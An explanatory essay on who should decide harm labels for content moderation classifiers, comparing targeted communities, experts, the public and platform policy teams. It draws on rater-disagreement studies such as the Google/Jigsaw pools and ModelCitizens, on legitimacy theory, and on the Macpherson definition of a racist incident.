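# Who should decide what counts as harmful content: targeted communities, experts, the public or platforms

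## What is a harm label, and who can decide it?

Social media companies, news sites and AI developers use software to find abusive posts in far more text than their staff could read. Developers train this software on examples that people have already judged. A harm label records a person's judgement that an item of content is, or is not, offensive, hateful, toxic or otherwise harmful. The people who assign these labels are called raters, or annotators in many papers. The reference label, also called the gold label or ground truth, is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system.

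People disagree about what is harmful, so a reference label always rests on somebody's judgement. Four groups have a serious claim to make that judgement. The first is the targeted community, the people whom a post attacks, mocks or describes. The second is domain experts, such as scholars of hate speech, experienced activists or lawyers. The third is a representative sample of the public, whose make-up matches that of a stated population. The fourth is the policy team, the staff who write the platform's content rules.

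### From a comment to its removal

Suppose one reader of a news site writes to another, "They should lock you up!" *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) uses this sentence to illustrate the boundary of hate speech. Suppose also that the comment becomes a training example for Perspective API, a free tool that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run the tool since 2017 and will switch it off after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

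Before raters can label a comment, somebody has to write a guideline with the definition and examples they will follow. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably drive someone out of the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that this public definition requires both rudeness and the likelihood of driving people away, whereas the instructions to raters required only one of the two. A rude joke that nobody would leave over is therefore not toxic by the definition, but raters could still label it toxic.

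Next, the raters read the comment. For one large Jigsaw data set, which used almost 9,000 raters, most comments went to between 3 and 10 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. An aggregation rule then combines their labels into one. If seven out of ten raters call the comment toxic, an averaging rule records 0.7. A majority vote records "toxic", as it would if all ten had agreed, so the three dissenting labels are lost from the data.

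Developers may use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into categories or scores them. Or they may keep the labels out of training and grade a finished classifier by how closely it matches them. Either way, the raters' judgement affects how comments they never saw are classified. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that other researchers used its scores as reference labels for their own classifiers.

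The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Suppose the classifier gives "They should lock you up!" a score of 0.75. In Talk, comment software for news sites, Coral set the default threshold at 0.8 and let each site change it, so by default this comment would not count as toxic. A researcher who uses a cut-off of 0.7, as some have, would count it as toxic with the same score. The threshold also doesn't determine what happens to comments above it. A site may warn the author, hold the comment for a moderator, hide it from readers who ask for a filter, or remove it.

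Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Hartmann and colleagues therefore argue that a score of 0.75 does not mean three in four readers would object, even though the averaging of raters' answers suggests it. They also argue that the score does not measure the severity of the harm.

### Three decisions and four candidates

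This chain contains three decisions that debates about moderation often treat as one. The first is what counts as harmful in general. The second, which includes both rating and aggregation, is whether a given comment fits that definition. The third is what happens to the comment and its author. A person can consistently accept one decision and reject the next. For example, someone can agree that "They should lock you up!" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition and still want it left alone.

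It is harder to say whether the threshold belongs to the definition of harm or to the choice of action. On a news site, setting it is part of choosing the action. In research, it has become part of the definition. Scholars turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no reference labels, using cut-offs they often did not report. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field's working definition of toxicity became whatever this one tool scored above the cut-off.

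The largest platforms separate writing rules from enforcing them, according to *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022). The paper compares paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users, but it covers only decisions to take a post down, not policymaking. That limit matters when reading any evidence on the subject, because a group that applies a rule well may have no particular claim to write it.

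The policy team usually writes the definition and chooses the action, while contractors and classifiers do most of the applying. (Some newer models read a written policy at the moment of use, so whoever writes that text sets the definition.) Members of targeted communities mostly take part as raters, helping to apply the definition. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on labelling for natural language processing, mentions a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help write the definition itself.

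Domain experts have more roles. They draft guidelines, settle disagreements between raters, and sit on panels such as Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions. The public mainly applies definitions, either as survey-style raters or as a jury of platform users. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, are a representative sample only if someone has selected them to match a population. A researcher who recruits whoever is available has not given the decision to the public, or to targeted communities, experts or platforms.

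### Offence, toxicity and hate speech

Offence is ordinarily a reaction. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) defines offensive content by the disgust or discomfort it causes, and gives severe but rational criticism as an example of a comment that can offend without being toxic. Builders of data sets often use other criteria. Under the OLID data set's definition, reproduced in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a post is offensive if it contains profanity, an insult, a threat or a targeted attack, whether or not it offends any reader. Another definition, included in *SMARTER* (2025), covers rude or hurtful language that someone uses to upset or embarrass people, so it depends partly on the author's purpose.

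Jigsaw defines toxicity by a comment's effect on a conversation. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which must be linked to a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) counts rude, disrespectful or unreasonable behaviour as toxic even when it targets no group. The working definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers attacks on people, or pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of an identity factor such as religion, ethnicity or gender. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the same page.

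The comment "They should lock you up!" shows how toxicity, offensiveness and hate speech differ. It is hostile enough to be toxic. It might offend the person it addresses, but they might instead be frightened or laugh. According to Khurana and colleagues, it is not hate speech, even if that person belongs to a minority, because nothing in the text connects the threat with membership of the group. Adding a slur for the group at the end would make that connection and turn the comment into hate speech.

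Hate speech can also contain no rude words, and whether it counts as hate speech then depends largely on the definition chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* lists four possible bases for a definition, taken from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm that speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words in it, and its bearing on people's dignity. A definition based on ideas can cover "Arabs out of France", one of the entry's examples, which a definition based on words misses because it contains no slur. But a definition based on ideas might also cover "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which conveys roughly the same idea more mildly and which, according to the entry, many people will find odious and many will not. A definition based on words would also include slurs that members of a group have reclaimed for themselves, along with slurs used as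 attacks.

Post thinks a definition must be justified by the results it achieves. Khurana and colleagues similarly argue that a platform that wants to keep its users safe may need a broad definition, while a system that supports law enforcement may need a narrow one. Writing a definition is therefore a less technical task than it looks, especially because calling something "hate speech" also condemns it.

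Who is fit to judge a harm also depends on how the harm is defined. If offence is defined as something readers feel, only readers can report it, but if it is defined by the words used, almost anyone with a good list of those words can find it. Judging harm to a group's dignity requires some knowledge of how society treats that group. Some scholars go further and deny that hatefulness is a matter of taste.

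### Whose view, or whose rule?

Raters asked whether a post is harmful can give their own view or apply a rule that somebody else has written. Röttger and colleagues call the first descriptive labelling and the second prescriptive labelling. To illustrate the contrast, they showed the same Twitter posts to separate groups of raters. The question for one group was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and raters were asked to ignore what other people might think. Another group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", given a link to detailed criteria, and asked to set personal feelings aside.

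Both groups could be asked to rate the comment "They should lock you up!" A "yes" from someone in the first group is a fact about that rater, and no guideline can show it to be mistaken. The second group has to apply the criteria. If these require an attack on a protected group, the correct answer is "no", however angry the comment makes the rater.

A descriptive label is therefore a kind of survey answer, and readers can't interpret it without knowing who answered. If six in ten people found a post hateful, that result means something different when they were all women journalists than when they were drawn from all adults. Anyone collecting such labels has to choose a population first and then recruit raters from it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this would take dozens or even hundreds of raters for every post.

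Under prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written guideline, so in principle their identity should make no difference to the label. Whoever writes the guideline decides what counts as harmful. These guidelines can be very long; the ones for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Because the rules are written down, outsiders who get to see them can challenge them.

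Disagreement between raters also means different things in prescriptive and descriptive work. In prescriptive work, it signals that a rater misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to limit the damage. In descriptive work, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to record, and a majority vote discards it. But raters in descriptive work also misread posts and click the wrong button, and without a rule to check against, these mistakes are hard to tell from honest differences of view.

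Röttger and colleagues consider neither the descriptive nor the prescriptive approach better in itself. A researcher who studies opinion needs descriptive data, while an engineer who must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive data. They object to data that is neither, which is common. Jigsaw's definition arguably produces such data, because raters received a written standard but each had to decide whether a comment was "unreasonable". *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) attributes such compromises to the purpose of definitions in computing, which are mostly guidelines for producing labels consistent enough to train a model, not attempts to settle what toxicity is.

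The two approaches also overlap in practice. No guideline covers every post, so raters sometimes have to rely on their own judgement, and it still matters who they are. Khurana and colleagues add that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech law consistently. They suggest deciding separately for each point how much to leave to raters. For instance, a project could define what counts as an attack but let raters say which groups they regard as possible targets.

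The usual measure of agreement between raters is Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A high alpha means that raters agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. In descriptive work, a low alpha may mean only that people see the matter differently.

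### Two senses of legitimacy

Agreement among raters doesn't show who should have been asked, which is a question of legitimacy. A body has normative legitimacy if its claim to decide is a good one, and perceived legitimacy if the people subject to its decisions accept its authority to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the second sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people may accept an order out of tradition, faith in its rulers or trust in its legality. Users could accept the authority of a platform's policy team without ever asking what entitles it to decide, and they could generally resent a panel of targeted users even if its claim was excellent.

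Philosophers have worked out the normative sense of authority mainly for states, but some of their accounts also apply here. Joseph Raz argues that a body has authority over people who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by using their own judgement. An expert panel would want to make this argument for itself. John Locke based authority on consent. A platform might claim that everyone who accepts its terms of use has consented, though it is doubtful how much consent a click expresses. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the laws themselves needed a democratic justification, which is much closer to the case for asking the public.

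Perceived legitimacy has its own practical importance. Pan and colleagues argue that even a perfect moderation process will not help a platform whose users reject its authority. Researchers can measure acceptance by surveying those users, but a survey cannot show that a body deserves it. Neither perceived nor deserved legitimacy guarantees a correct label. John Rawls allowed that an institution may be legitimate and still unjust, and similarly a body with every right to rule on a comment may misjudge it.

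## How much do labels change with the people who give them?

It would hardly matter who decided if all four candidates labelled posts in much the same way. Most research on this compares ingroup raters, who identify with the group a post targets, with outgroup raters, who do not. Their labels differ, but the size of the difference depends on whether one looks at averages, single posts or single people.

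### Three pools, the same comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), an early large comparison from Google and Jigsaw, used three pools of American raters: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Each pool labelled the same 25,500 comments from news sites, with five raters per comment, for a total of 127,500 responses per pool. The researchers chose a third of the comments because they mentioned African Americans, a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest without regard to either group.

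On average the pools hardly differed. The odds that a control rater would give a more toxic rating were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, that ratio would put the control pool at about 19.3%. The difference is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one as large, but with so many responses even a trivial difference can be significant. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings. Both specialised pools were slightly more likely than the control pool to label a comment an attack on someone's identity, while the African American pool was slightly less likely to label one an insult.

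These averages hide disagreements on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean rating differed from a specialised pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The control pool was harsher about as often as it was milder, so the gaps cancelled out. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages matched. Some of the 12% must be due to chance, since two random groups of five people would also sometimes differ by a point. Comments about race or sexuality may also divide raters within every pool.

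The ratings of individual comments are more informative than the totals. All five control raters marked as toxic a sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist", but none of the five African American raters did. Every African American rater, but no control rater, objected to a complaint that a news story had failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white. Jus' sayin'". Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour.

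Goyal and colleagues took these examples from the hundred comments with the largest gaps, so they are extreme cases. Still, they suggest that the control raters reacted to the mention of race or sexuality in comments that complained about prejudice, and accepted hostile insinuations when the language was calm. Open abuse might have divided the pools less, but to spare the raters, the researchers limited comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 to 30% of the sample.

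### Missed harm and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight targeted groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, LGBTQ people, and women. Its data set has 6,822 posts and about 40,000 ratings from 828 people in the United States, hired through the recruitment site Prolific. Three raters from the targeted group and three from outside it scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it was to that group. A score above 3 counted as toxic.

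The posts are less natural than those in the Google study. The researchers took 2,520 of them from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities. For the other 4,302, they had the language model GPT-4o write short Reddit-style conversations, some hostile and some friendly, around the same statements. Because the raters judged imitations of online speech, the results may not carry over exactly to what people actually post.

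Ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues divide these disagreements into missed harm, where outgroup raters don't flag a post that ingroup raters find harmful, and amplified harm, where outgroup raters flag a post that ingroup raters find harmless. Amplified harm was more common overall, and it made up most of the disagreements on posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common on posts about Asians, and the two kinds were roughly balanced on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

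On this evidence, giving the decision to targeted communities would make moderation stricter on posts about some groups and more lenient on posts about others. A platform that switched from outgroup to ingroup labels would flag more posts about Asians and fewer about women. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some groups and so overestimate harm to them. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

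The 27.5% needs the same caution as Goyal and colleagues' 12%, because a panel of three is very small. If 70% of people in every group would call a post toxic, two random panels of three, each deciding by majority, would reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if 95% would call it toxic. Some of the disagreement in ModelCitizens must come from this kind of chance, but the total doesn't show how much.

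Chance cannot easily explain the direction of the disagreements, however. If ingroup and outgroup raters judged alike, missed and amplified harm would be about equally common for every group. The lopsided results for Asians, women and LGBTQ people are therefore better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5% figure is. Chance alone would produce balanced results like those for Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, but so would real differences that cancel out.

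When raters saw a statement inside a conversation, ingroup and outgroup labels moved closer together for posts about Asian and Black people. They moved further apart for the other six groups, mostly because outgroup raters missed more harm. The difference between communities' labels therefore depends partly on how much of the conversation raters can see.

To say that outgroup raters "missed" or "amplified" harm is to assume that the ingroup's label is correct. Someone who started from the outgroup's labels could describe the same posts as false alarms and oversights by the ingroup. Suvarna and colleagues have some support for their choice of words, because they asked raters about harm to the targeted group, and members of that group presumably know more about it than outsiders do. But agreement among all six raters was limited, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ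 people to 0.47 for posts about women, and people inside a community also disagree with each other.

### What a group predicts about one person

A platform that hires raters from the targeted group may not get the labels typical of that group, because each rater may judge differently from the group's average. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring one person's behaviour from a group's average the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research. White raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but a particular white rater may not be.

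One study tested how much knowing a rater's group helps predict that person's labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters. The researchers trained a model to predict each rater's labels, then added a component for the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In a third version, they shuffled the raters among these groups at random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with using random groups or no groups. For women's labels, the model scored 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real ones and 62.41 with random ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

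That model was trained on examples of every rater's labels, so information about their groups may have added nothing. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters whose labels were not in the training data. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five collections of labels from 2,614 raters, two of which concerned offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. For raters in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, and adding an identification number improved them much more. For new raters, the four attributes made almost no difference.

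The researchers then found that most of the gain from using attributes came from raters with a combination of attributes that nobody else in the test data shared. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she labels but almost nothing about how Hispanic women label in general.

These findings are compatible with a real difference between groups. Suppose 60% of ingroup raters and 50% of outgroup raters would call a post toxic. If a researcher asks 1,000 people from each group, the gap will be more than four times its standard error, far too large to be chance. But anyone who guesses an ingroup member's label from the group's majority view will be wrong 40% of the time. Two ingroup raters will agree 52% of the time, and an ingroup and an outgroup rater will agree 50% of the time. Group membership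 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in labels in this example.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, model a label as the sum of three parts: a baseline for the post, a shift for the rater's group, and a remainder specific to the rater. Averaging the labels of *n* people from one group cuts the variance of the remainder to 1/*n* but leaves the group's shift unchanged, so a shift too small to detect in one person's label becomes clear in the average of a thousand.

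In three data sets on offensive or unsafe content, Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same item. Overall agreement between raters was 63% to 71%, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. Giving language models the raters' demographics barely improved their predictions of individual labels, but it reduced their average squared error in predicting the whole population's view of an item from 0.191 to about 0.13.

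Labels usually depend far more on a post's content than on who reads it. In an experiment from *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination could flag comments about either side. They flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. Across both sides, they flagged 52.4% of abusive comments but only 1.6% of critical ones.

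Some apparent group differences may really be the habits of a few people. One strict woman who labels fifty comments adds fifty harsh labels to the women's total. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, therefore used a statistical model that accounts for how strict each rater is. In two data sets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no characteristic of the raters then had a clear effect by itself. The remaining effects depended on the post or on a second characteristic. Hateful words, for instance, affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a third data set, women seemed to give higher ratings than men to posts with slurs about prostitution.

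That last result points to a weakness in using the null findings against targeted communities. Many of those findings come from studies of broad attributes and mixed content, where a woman's labels for a rude comment about football count as much as her labels for a misogynist one. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues found almost no significant differences between men and women, but their four tasks were judging emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment, and whether one statement follows from another. They had thought gender might matter even there, but they also describe emotion and sentiment as perhaps less clearly linked to identity than hate speech is. Orlikowski and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that they would expect annotators' groups to matter more when the content is about those groups, which is the case that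 the Google study and ModelCitizens examined.

Other work supports this more limited claim. Cai and Zafarani, in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), found that demographic information improved predictions of hate speech labels mainly on posts that raters disagreed about and whose text alone was ambiguous. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), studied polarised labels, which form separate clusters instead of gathering around one value. They linked polarisation to the raters' ethnicity in three of four data sets, although the effect for African American raters changed direction between data sets. Comments with only about five raters often showed polarisation that no way of grouping those raters could explain. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable answer.

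Few projects pay for 20 raters. For the post that 60% of ingroup and 50% of outgroup raters would call toxic, a panel of three ingroup raters would call it toxic by majority vote about 65% of the time, and a panel of three outgroup raters 50% of the time. Recruiting from the targeted community makes a toxic verdict more likely, but on a post this divisive the verdict still depends heavily on which three people are on the panel. Estimating the community's view with some confidence takes a large enough group of raters, so one member's label isn't enough.

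### Why accuracy cannot choose the authority

Training one classifier on each group's labels and comparing the classifiers' accuracy would not settle which group should decide what counts as harmful. Accuracy is the share of test posts on which a classifier's output matches the reference label, so the developer would first have to choose who supplies the reference labels.

Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of BERT, a language model, each on the labels from one of their three pools. One test comment came from a supporter of "the LGBT cause" who objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The classifier trained on the control pool's labels gave it a toxicity score of 0.520, and the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels gave it 0.115. With a threshold of 0.5, only the control classifier would have flagged it. The LGBTQ classifier wasn't always more lenient towards comments that supported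 gay people, though. It gave 0.733 to a comment that defended them against the charge of failing to love God, while the control classifier gave the same comment 0.385.

The researchers then scored the three classifiers on artificial sentences, a set of test cases called HateCheck, and comments from Civil Comments, the archive that had also supplied the pools' comments. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

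| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's classifier came first on two of the test sets and last on the third. The ranking of the pools therefore depends on which test set is used, and so on the judgement of the people who labelled it. Goyal and colleagues note that nobody had specifically recruited members of the affected communities to label the standard tests, and they ask who gets to decide which models are state of the art.

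The difficulty is easier to see in ModelCitizens, which used ingroup labels both to train one version of Llama 3.1 and to test all three. The model matched the ingroup label on 75.2% of test posts when trained on ingroup labels, 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both groups, and 72.3% when trained on outgroup labels. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that ingroup labels may provide a more reliable signal, which is missing from outgroup labels and weakened when the two are combined.

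The test set had 669 posts, so the three percentages correspond to 503, 501 and 484 correct answers. Ingroup labels led combined labels by two posts. Any one of these scores could easily change by three percentage points in another sample of the same size, so the test provides no real evidence that adding outgroup raters makes the labels worse.

The lead over outgroup labels is 19 posts, which is harder to dismiss as luck. But the ingroup had a built-in advantage because its own labels were the reference. Ingroup and outgroup labels differ on 27.5% of the whole data set. If the same holds for the test posts, a classifier that reproduced every outgroup label would score 72.5%, almost exactly what the real one scored. A perfect copy of the ingroup would also score 72.5% if outgroup labels were the reference, but the researchers report no such test. The result shows that a classifier learns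 a group's judgements better from that group than from another, as expected, and this would be just as true of a group with no claim to decide what counts as harmful.

The paper's conclusion about existing tools has a similar problem. Perspective API matched the ingroup's labels on 58.6% of test posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6%. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may come from developers' reliance on outgroup labels. But their outgroup raters flagged more posts than the ingroup did, while the tools missed many posts the ingroup called toxic. A simpler explanation is that the tools flagged very few posts. The ingroup labeled about 40% of the posts in the data set toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would have matched the ingroup's labels about 60% of the time. The researchers counted a post as toxic for Perspective only if it scored at least 0.7, and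 a lower threshold might have given a different result.

Once someone has decided on other grounds whose labels should count, accuracy is useful because it measures how closely a classifier matches those labels. For those who choose targeted communities, ModelCitizens shows that the best classifier in the study still differed from the communities' labels on a quarter of the posts.

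## Why give the decision to the community a post targets?

Accuracy cannot show whose labels should count, so people who want targeted communities to decide need other reasons. The main ones are that members know things about a post that outsiders don't, that they have to live with the decision, and that earlier moderation systems wronged them. Only the first implies that members label posts more accurately than outsiders. The other two arguments could succeed even if outsiders labelled every post equally well.

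*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) draws on Steve Coyne's 2026 work, which distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who hold authority. A developer who finds better evidence may overrule community members who only supply evidence, but needs a stronger reason than disagreement to overrule members who have authority to speak for their group.

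### What members know

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s. They hold that people's social position affects what they can easily learn, and that people with little power often understand a society better than those who run it, because they have to. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gives the example of Black women working as servants in white American households, who saw white families at close range and knew Black life first-hand, while their employers usually knew only white life. The philosopher Sandra Harding concludes that research becomes more objective when it starts from the lives of marginalised people.

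The theory predicts that outsiders will miss some insults in posts and mistake some harmless talk for abuse. The "Jus' sayin'" comment in the Google study, which all five African American raters and no control rater found toxic, looks like a missed insult. Reclaimed slurs are the standard example of the second mistake. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, note that the same word can be a slur or a reclaimed term depending on who uses it and where. They want researchers to put the "lived expertise" of affected communities ahead of their own.

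Members probably have the greatest advantage in interpreting their own group's speech. They have less of an advantage with coded insults, because attackers invent these, often to escape notice. Someone who reads extremist forums for a living may recognise a new code before the people it insults do. In 2016, antisemites on Twitter were putting triple parentheses around the names of Jewish people, and many users, including Jewish ones, learned what the parentheses meant only from press reports.

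What a post means is also a separate question from how bad it is. Once a member has explained a coded phrase or an in-joke, an outsider can often check the explanation and apply it to the next post. To the extent that this works, the argument supports consulting members rather than leaving the decision to them. A standpoint theorist could reply that much of this knowledge is hard to write down and is needed again for every new joke. Researchers could test that by giving outsiders a guideline written by members and counting how many jokes they still misread, using explanations from the people who wrote the jokes as the standard. ModelCitizens cannot settle the question because it treated the ingroup's labels as correct.

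The standpoint theorist Donna Haraway warned in her 1988 essay on "situated knowledges" against romanticising the view of the less powerful. She thought it worth seeking out but still open to criticism. Many standpoint theorists add that people are not born with a standpoint and have to achieve one by thinking through their situation together. A crowd worker who identifies as Asian on a form and then labels posts alone has not necessarily done so. The theory therefore supports deliberation in groups more than the usual practice of hiring raters from the targeted community individually.

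### Who has to live with the decision

According to the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined this principle in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, as a way to decide who should belong to a democracy's electorate. A vote cannot settle that question, because someone must first decide who may vote.

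The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them gives targeted communities a claim that doesn't depend on skill. When a platform leaves abuse up, their members are the ones who read it, and some stop posting or leave. Tenants should have a say in their building's rules even if the landlord knows more about buildings. Likewise, community members should have a say in how harm is defined even if a well-trained outsider would apply the definition just as well.

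But removing a post also affects the person who wrote it and readers who wanted to see it. Who is affected depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. To avoid this circularity, Goodin's version of the principle counts everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. On a worldwide platform, this supports asking all users more than it supports asking the targeted community.

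One argument is that people should have influence in proportion to their stakes, a view that Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend for democracy in general. A speaker whose post is removed can usually rephrase it, while the target of a campaign may receive hundreds of posts. The argument works reasonably well for setting a general definition of harm, which governs many posts at once. It works less well for judging individual posts, because a speaker who earns a living from an account may lose more if it is closed than any one member of a large group loses from a mild joke.

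Members of targeted communities have a reason to write rules carefully, because a rule that is too broad will silence some of them too. But this incentive protects outsiders only when they say the kinds of things members say. A religious community, for example, could ban harsh criticism of its faith while barely restricting what most believers say.

A more radical reply is that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on it. Similarly, a person who wants to insult others might have an interest in doing so but no claim to help write the rules. But this assumes that the post is an insult, which is often the point in dispute. Nozick's example is also an equally strong objection to giving the targeted community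 a say on the grounds that the post affects them.

A more promising approach is to separate the decision about what counts as harmful from the decision to act against a speaker. The community could have the largest say in the first, and speakers could get notice and an appeal before a platform makes the second. This would protect speakers less on a platform that automatically removes whatever meets the definition. The all-affected principle therefore supports giving targeted communities a large say, but not sole control.

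### What earlier systems owe

Fortuna and colleagues point out that the errors of hate speech classifiers disproportionately affect marginalised communities, both by leaving white supremacist posts up and by taking down posts by members of those communities. One study behind this claim, by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues, found that Perspective API scored some drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens often exchange mock insults.

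On the repair argument, a developer whose system silenced the people it was supposed to protect owes them a remedy. Giving them control over the labels is a fitting remedy, because part of the wrong was that nobody asked them what their own words meant. The developer is also badly placed to certify that it has corrected its own mistakes.

It is harder to show that the remedy must be to give the community authority over the decision. A platform could restore the posts it wrongly removed, pay compensation, or retrain its classifier on better labels from any source. Similarly, a customer whose bank wrongly closed her account can demand the account back, and perhaps some money, but not a seat on the board. The comparison doesn't hold if the mistakes keep recurring, because changing who decides may then be the only way to stop them.

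The argument from repair also applies to fewer cases than the argument from stakes. It gives a community a claim only against the developer or platform that harmed it, and presumably only until the damage has been repaired. A group that has only recently become a target has plenty at stake but may have no past wrong to repair.

### The Macpherson rule

British policing offers a precedent for giving weight to the victim's view. In 1993 a gang of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London. A public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, found that many officers had failed to recognise the murder as racially motivated, according to The Independent. In 1999 the inquiry recommended that police treat as racist any incident "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person". All police forces adopted this definition on 28 April 1999, according to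 a minister's answer in Hansard (1999), Parliament's official record.

The change was smaller than people often suppose. The previous definition already counted an incident if anyone alleged a racial motive, or if the reporting or investigating officer thought there was one. The new wording put the victim first, no longer singled out the officer's opinion, and required only a perception of racism. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, the principles behind the reform included the need for a common definition and the recognition that the public under-reports racial incidents.

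Under the rule, a perception is enough for police to record an incident as racist and investigate it, but a court still needs proof of racial hostility to convict someone of a racially aggravated offence. A low bar makes sense at the start because police can close a groundless case later, whereas an officer who wrongly dismisses a report will never find the evidence.

By analogy, a community member's harm label could send a post to a moderator, or add it to a count of reported abuse, without settling whether the post is hateful or should come down. A developer who trains a classifier to delete whatever members have flagged skips both of those judgments.

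The rule is also an awkward precedent for giving targeted communities exclusive control. It counts the perception of "any other person", so a white bystander's report has the same effect as a Black victim's. It also requires only one report. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 10% chance of flagging a certain post. At least one of them will flag it about 41% of the time, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. A single flag may therefore be a sensible reason to review a post, but it is a poor basis for deleting it.

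Even being named in a record can worry people. Chahal (1999), in *The Stephen Lawrence Inquiry Report, Racist Harassment and Racist Incidents*, quotes a newspaper columnist who called the inquiry's definition of a racist incident a "blank cheque" for anyone with a grievance against someone of another race. The inquiry also wanted police to record incidents that were not crimes, and these records became controversial. In *New Code and guidance for non-crime hate incidents*, the College of Policing told officers not to record reports that were trivial or irrational, or that gave no basis for concluding that hostility was the motive.

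A new system is due to replace non-crime hate incidents, according to the College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026). Its records will not use terms such as "victim" and "suspect". The Home Office has accepted the plan, which it says will stop police from recording lawful free speech. A platform could face a similar dispute if members' flags stayed on a user's file or reduced the reach of later posts.

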